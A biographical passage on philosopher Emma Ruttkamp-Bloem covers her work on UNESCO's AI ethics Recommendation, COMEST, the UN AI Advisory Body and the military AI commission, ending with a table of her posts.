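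Some passages resemble Ruttkamp-Bloem's published views. The September draft describes ethics as a "dynamic basis" for judging technology, and it says states should make travel to international meetings easier for people from poorer countries, as she did in her 2023 chapter on Africa. When the United Kingdom asked where a paragraph on human interconnectedness came from, the answer was *Ubuntu*, which she also discussed in that chapter. However, the drafts don't show who wrote which passage, and any of the other 23 experts could have suggested these ideas. The group's discussions may also have influenced her later work.

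### The adopted Recommendation

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO says that 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, without a formal vote. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time and had followed the negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

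The text has three layers:

- **Values:** human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusion; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies.
- **Principles:** proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness; and governance that adapts and involves everyone affected.
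- **Policy areas:** ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health.

Each layer is more concrete than the one before. For example, human dignity is a value, and privacy is a principle that protects it. Under data policy, states should then ensure that people can see and erase their personal data in AI systems, with some exceptions. When principles conflict, people have to weigh them case by case within the limits of human rights law.

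The Recommendation deliberately gives no fixed definition of AI, because the technology would outgrow one. It covers systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". This wording is vague, but it still plainly covers the chatbots and AI agents that became common after 2021.

### Her case for global regulation

Ruttkamp-Bloem defended the project in a lecture to scientists on 2 March 2023. According to her slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2023), she began with who controls the technology, saying that groups in the United States and China held most AI patents. She then listed problems that arise when companies regulate themselves, including human rights and privacy violations, bias, and disputes over who owns data. She also mentioned "ethics blue-washing", which is much the same as ethics-washing.

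She argued that regulation has to be global, drawing on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who held that modern risks cross borders and threaten everyone, including future generations. She added that AI can reach so deeply into people's lives that harm to individuals eventually becomes harm to humanity. She also argued that countries need to cooperate to stop ethics dumping, and warned that growing inequality would make people less willing to follow any rules.

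She thought global regulation was possible if the people negotiating it practised epistemic justice, by hearing each other out, and chose their words carefully. The drafting history partly supports her. States as far apart as Iran, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed on a text, largely by arguing over its wording. They also reached agreement by dropping some proposals. For instance, people's "right to be aware" that an algorithm is making a decision became a statement that they "should be fully informed", because some states wanted to keep to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

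The argument about ethics dumping is the most convincing part of her case, because one country cannot solve that problem alone. If it tightens its rules, a company can go elsewhere. A common standard prevents this only if the countries with weak rules implement it, and the Recommendation leaves that up to them. Her reasons for global regulation therefore support a treaty more strongly than they support the voluntary text UNESCO adopted. But a treaty would have bound only the states that ratified it, and the negotiations give little sign that many wanted one.

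### From principles to practice

Critics of the Recommendation object that it is not binding and that its principles are too broad to guide action. UNESCO's main response to the second objection is a pair of tools that the experts had already called for in September 2020: a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for particular AI systems. UNESCO launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022.

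By then, Ruttkamp-Bloem was a former chair of the drafting group and a member of the expert group working on implementation, according to the World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*. UNESCO's staff did the main work on the readiness assessment with the experts' guidance, as UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains, so her part in it was advisory.

The staff built the readiness assessment by turning the Recommendation's broad headings into specific indicators in five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. UNESCO hires experts in the country to collect the information and write a report. These experts check whether laws and policies are adequate and whether public servants have the technical skills they need, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing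 ethical AI policy*.

Chile was the first country to finish its assessment. According to Indice Latam, a local consulting firm under contract to UNESCO ran the process in four phases and took less than a year. Chile later launched a national AI policy and introduced an AI bill. A voluntary text can acquire legal force this way, but only if parliament passes the law. India's assessment came out in February 2026. More than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society contributed to it, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

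At least 50 countries, and probably more, had started an assessment with the tool by 2026. Indice Latam put the number working with it at about 50, including 14 in Latin America, at a time when Uruguay, Cuba and the Dominican Republic had yet to publish their reports. In 2024 UNESCO helped 60 member states bring the Recommendation into their laws and policies, but that work is broader than using the tool.

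The ethical impact assessment works at a smaller scale. Suppose a city wants to buy software that ranks applicants for public housing. Following the Recommendation, officials would first ask whether AI is suitable for the task. They would then work out whom the system might harm, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups, and have it tested before anyone relied on it. They would also make sure that auditors could trace how it reached its rankings, and bring in outside reviewers. This largely answers the complaint about breadth, because "fairness" becomes a set of questions about one system and the people it affects.

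Neither tool resolves the complaint that the Recommendation isn't binding. In 2021 Russia objected to the provisions on both, and other states pointed out that UNESCO would work only with "interested" member states, a word they had added during the talks. A government that doesn't want to know how its systems affect people can therefore decline to take part. The experts had also wanted public authorities to open their impact assessments to the public, but the states changed the text to ask for this only "where appropriate".

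Companies have even more freedom. A UNESCO report compared corporate practice with the Recommendation and found that 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* adds that companies were sidelining human rights and environmental effects when they managed AI risks. Ruttkamp-Bloem's earlier complaint about guidelines therefore seems to apply to the Recommendation, whose drafting she led, although these figures cannot show whether companies would have done worse without it.

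## UN and UNESCO advisory posts, honours and current roles

Ruttkamp-Bloem took on several other international posts during and after the drafting of the Recommendation, all of them advisory. She could help shape proposals, but governments decided what to do with them. Most of these bodies publish under a collective name, so her own contributions are harder to establish than their recommendations.

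### COMEST

UNESCO set up COMEST in 1998 to advise it on the ethics of science and technology. According to Sorbonne University, UNESCO's Director-General appoints COMEST's 18 scholars, who come from different fields and regions and serve as individuals. COMEST also has 11 ex officio members. It cannot make rules, but its advice can lead to them, as when its 2019 study of AI helped lead to the Recommendation.

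The University of Pretoria announced Ruttkamp-Bloem's appointment on 24 April 2020 in *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020). She was the only South African member, appointed for a four-year term, and said her focus was always "to ensure that a voice from Africa is heard". UNESCO later extended her membership to 2027 (*Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*, 2024). By 2024, four of the 18 members came from African countries (Malawi, Morocco, South Africa and Zimbabwe).

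In 2022, according to the World Science Forum, she was COMEST's rapporteur, the officer who reports on its discussions. She was elected chair in 2023, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy Areas of Supervisory Expertise*, which does not give the month. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek was still chair that April, when IUSS Pavia (2023), an Italian university, listed him and Ruttkamp-Bloem on the programme of a meeting about climate engineering. She may have taken over at COMEST's ordinary session that September.

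Her first major report as chair was also about climate engineering, which is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. Some methods remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others, such as seeding clouds with salt, reflect more sunlight back into space and are riskier. The risks would also fall unevenly, since a country that cooled the planet for its own benefit might change the rainfall elsewhere. UNESCO published the report in November 2023, just before the COP28 climate summit in Dubai. At a press briefing covered in Down To Earth's *Must assess ethical, social and cultural risks of climate engineering* (2023), Ruttkamp-Bloem said COMEST wanted governments to assess the ethical, social and cultural effects of these technologies alongside their talks on climate action. She presented the report but probably had a limited part in it as chair, because COMEST must have done much of the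 work under Verbeek. Science News interviewed one of its authors, Inés Camilloni, a climate scientist from Buenos Aires, for *A new UN report lays out an ethical framework for climate engineering*.

The Engineer's *UNESCO report warns of geoengineering risks* quotes her as saying that people "must fully understand" the effects of these technologies before pursuing them. Taken literally, that would rule out all climate engineering, because nobody can fully understand in advance the effects of cooling a planet. The remark also fits poorly with *The Role of Ethics in Scientific Knowledge and Emergent Technology*, a lecture planned for UCT Summer School in January 2025 but cancelled by the organisers, in which she was to argue that ethics enables science and technology rather than hindering them. Ethics can do both, and delaying climate engineering may be right.

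COMEST's second report from this period is about quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations that would take ordinary computers too long. Kettemann (2025), in *Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*, describes it as continuing COMEST's work on robots, AI and the Internet of Things. COMEST set up a working group in September 2023, and the report came out in 2025. Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired COMEST for much of that time, so she had more opportunity to influence this report than the one on climate engineering.

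It is unclear whether she still chairs COMEST in late 2026. She was last confirmed as chair on 6 March 2025, when she appeared in that role in The RegulatingAI Podcast's *UNESCO's AI Ethics Framework Ft. Prof. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2025).

### The UN Advisory Body on AI

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. The UN chose the 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity.

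Ruttkamp-Bloem was a member of the UN's AI advisory body. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the membership was unusually mixed. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish government minister for AI, and James Manyika of Google were co-chairs. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for her audits of AI training data; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. The body wrote an interim report in under two months, spent five months consulting more than 2,000 people, and finished the final report in under three more months.

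That final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in 2024. The members looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. Most of those 118 were in the global South. They also found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. Their main proposals were:

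- an independent scientific panel, which would publish a yearly report on what AI can do and what risks it brings, with shorter reports in between;
- a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments, companies and civil society would compare their approaches and could report serious AI incidents;
- a standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and ways of measuring AI systems, because standards bodies use words such as "fairness" and "safety" without agreed meanings;
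- a network of training centres, to give people in poorer countries access to expertise, computing power and data;
- a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, to coordinate the rest.

None of these bodies could compel a company or a government to do anything. The members had themselves complained that "compliance often rests on voluntarism", the same weakness that critics see in UNESCO's Recommendation, but they proposed no remedy for it. Their proposals better address the other two problems they described, the exclusion of most countries and the lack of shared information.

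Several passages in the text resemble Ruttkamp-Bloem's own views. The members wanted governance to rest on international human rights law and countries to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights, which is close to her worry about ethics dumping. They also suggested that governments keep using UNESCO's readiness assessment. But they called the text a majority consensus and did not expect any member to endorse every point, so it cannot show what she thought about a particular proposal. Her own lectures are better evidence. In 2023, around the time she joined, she spoke publicly about inclusion in a Washington keynote called "Inclusivity and the Rule of Law in AI Governance".

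### What happened to the proposed scientific panel

The Advisory Body modelled its scientific panel on AI partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess climate research for governments. The UN General Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025. According to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, Guterres openly called for candidates in October and recommended 40 people on 4 February 2026.

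The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February for three-year terms. UNESCO was one of the three UN bodies that reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The UN's *Panel Members* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

Vukosi Marivate, a colleague of Ruttkamp-Bloem's at Pretoria, is on the panel, though she is not. He directs the university's African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence and builds language models for African languages. He is also a chief investigator at the research foundation of Masakhane, the organisation whose principles Ruttkamp-Bloem compared with Western ones. The University of Pretoria's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate appointed to UN Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) presents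 the appointment as a way of bringing African perspectives and languages into the evidence that governments use. Ruttkamp-Bloem argued for this kind of inclusion in 2023, though nothing suggests that she had a part in his selection.

The panel was due to present its first annual report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting that closely matches the Advisory Body's second proposal. Governments therefore took up at least two of the body's ideas within two years, which is quick for the UN. These ideas were among the easiest to accept, because neither a panel that assesses evidence nor a meeting that compares policies binds any government.

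### Military AI

Ruttkamp-Bloem also advised the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government launched the commission at a 2023 summit in The Hague to bring together the separate groups working on military AI and help countries develop shared norms. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies ran its secretariat. The commission published its report and closed in September 2025.

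Ruttkamp-Bloem was a member of GC REAIM's Expert Advisory Group, not a commissioner. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* lists her as the only expert for Africa, alongside three African commissioners. The chair, former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, and the 17 commissioners took sole responsibility for the conclusions of GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), but they said that the experts' advice had informed parts of it. Some experts also wrote policy notes under their own names, but none of the nine in HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications* is by Ruttkamp-Bloem.

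The report's main idea is "responsibility by design", which means that militaries and their suppliers should build ethical and legal requirements into an AI system from the start and, for as long as it is in use, keep checking that the system and the institutions using it meet them. For example, if an army wanted software to help analysts identify targets, its lawyers would help set the requirements before engineers wrote any code, and commanders would monitor how analysts used the software after the army adopted it.

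The commissioners also set firm limits. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, summarised them at a meeting in October 2025, according to her office's account, *Responsible by Design* (UNODA, 2025). The commissioners said that AI should not select and attack targets autonomously, and that states should keep it out of decisions about nuclear weapons. They wanted a legally binding agreement that humans will always make the decision to use those weapons. They also proposed a permanent international dialogue on military AI, open to all states.

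These limits are firmer than the Recommendation's rule on life-and-death decisions, a rule that states had softened. But the commissioners did not need governments to approve their text. Only states can turn the limits into law, and those with the most advanced weapons would have to give up the most.

The proposal for a dialogue resembles the UN Advisory Body's, and the two groups did not reach it entirely independently. Two of the commissioners, Yi Zeng and Jimena Viveros, had served on the Advisory Body, as had Ruttkamp-Bloem and at least two of the other experts. Edson Prestes, another of the commission's experts, had been in the UNESCO group she chaired. Using the same people saves time because they already know the arguments, but it also makes agreement between such reports weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it appears.

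Her own position on autonomous weapons is hard to establish. A list of the experts from HCSS (2024) attributes to her a statement that favours a total ban in principle, but it attributes the same words to two other experts. At least two of the three attributions are probably mistakes, so the statement is poor evidence of what she thinks. In 2020 she named lethal autonomous weapons as a threat. Her "AI for Society" series held a symposium on AI and the military on 8 November 2024, where Tollon, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, spoke about Project Maven, a US military AI programme.

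### African Union, company and academic work

By 2022 Ruttkamp-Bloem belonged to a consultative roundtable on ethics at the African Union Development Agency. She has also worked on AI ethics projects with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors how African states respect the rights in the African Charter. This work is closer to the subject of her 2023 chapter on Africa than her UN posts are. Her published biographies do not describe the projects' results.

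She has sat on advisory boards for SAP, a German software company, and WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on AI and society, according to a biography from HCSS. She also consults for other companies. Working with companies gives her a chance to find out why developers ignore guidelines, but the work is limited because a company can choose its advisers and disregard their advice. The biography gives no dates for these boards or examples of her advice.

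She is an associate editor of *Science and Engineering Ethics* and co-edited *Selected Issues in the Ethics of AI* (2022). In her older field, according to AIPS, she is on the editorial board of the Synthese Library, a philosophy book series, and has been South Africa's elected representative at the International Union of the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology since 2014.

### Honours and the UNESCO Chair

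In 2022 the organisation Women in AI Ethics included Ruttkamp-Bloem in its list of "100 brilliant women in AI ethics". Her other main honour is membership of the International Academy for the Philosophy of Science. The academy describes her as a corresponding member, but her HCSS biography lists her as a full member. The academy may have promoted her since it wrote its profile, or the biography may be wrong. Neither source gives the year of her election.

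She may also be involved in a UNESCO Chair, a project that a university runs under UNESCO's name. Tollon's CV, which runs into 2026, lists a Chair called "AI for Community Resilience" under external funding, with Ruttkamp-Bloem as collaborator and a sum of $342,670.87. Tollon is well placed to know, since he is a research associate of CAIR at Pretoria and names her as a referee. But his CV entry is the only evidence for the Chair and omits its holder, host university and start date, so the Chair is best treated as unconfirmed.

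### Which posts are current?

Many online profiles list her expired posts as current. For example, the biography that HCSS published with the military AI report in September 2025 still listed her as a member of the "newly convened" UN Advisory Body, whose term had ended eleven months earlier. The same biography is the main source for her seats on company and research boards, so those entries in the table may also be out of date.

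| Body | Role | Dates | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pretoria | Head of philosophy | From 2011, perhaps with a break | June 2026 |
| CAIR | Leader of the AI ethics group | By April 2020 onwards | June 2026 |
| UNESCO expert group | Chair | From 2020 | Ended by 2022 |
| UNESCO group on implementing the Recommendation | Member | By 2022 | 2022 |
| COMEST | Member | 2020 to 2027 | August 2024 |
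| COMEST | Rapporteur | In 2022 | Ended by late 2023 |
| COMEST | Chair | From 2023 | March 2025 |
| UN Advisory Body | Member | October 2023 to October 2024 | Ended |
| GC REAIM | Expert adviser | By December 2024 to September 2025 | Ended |
| African Union Development Agency | Member of ethics roundtable | By 2022 | 2022 |
| SAP and WASP-HS | Advisory board member | Unknown | September 2025, in an outdated biography |
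| *Science and Engineering Ethics* | Associate editor | Unknown | September 2025, in the same biography |
| UNESCO Chair, "AI for Community Resilience" | Unclear | Unknown | Only in a collaborator's CV, 2026 |
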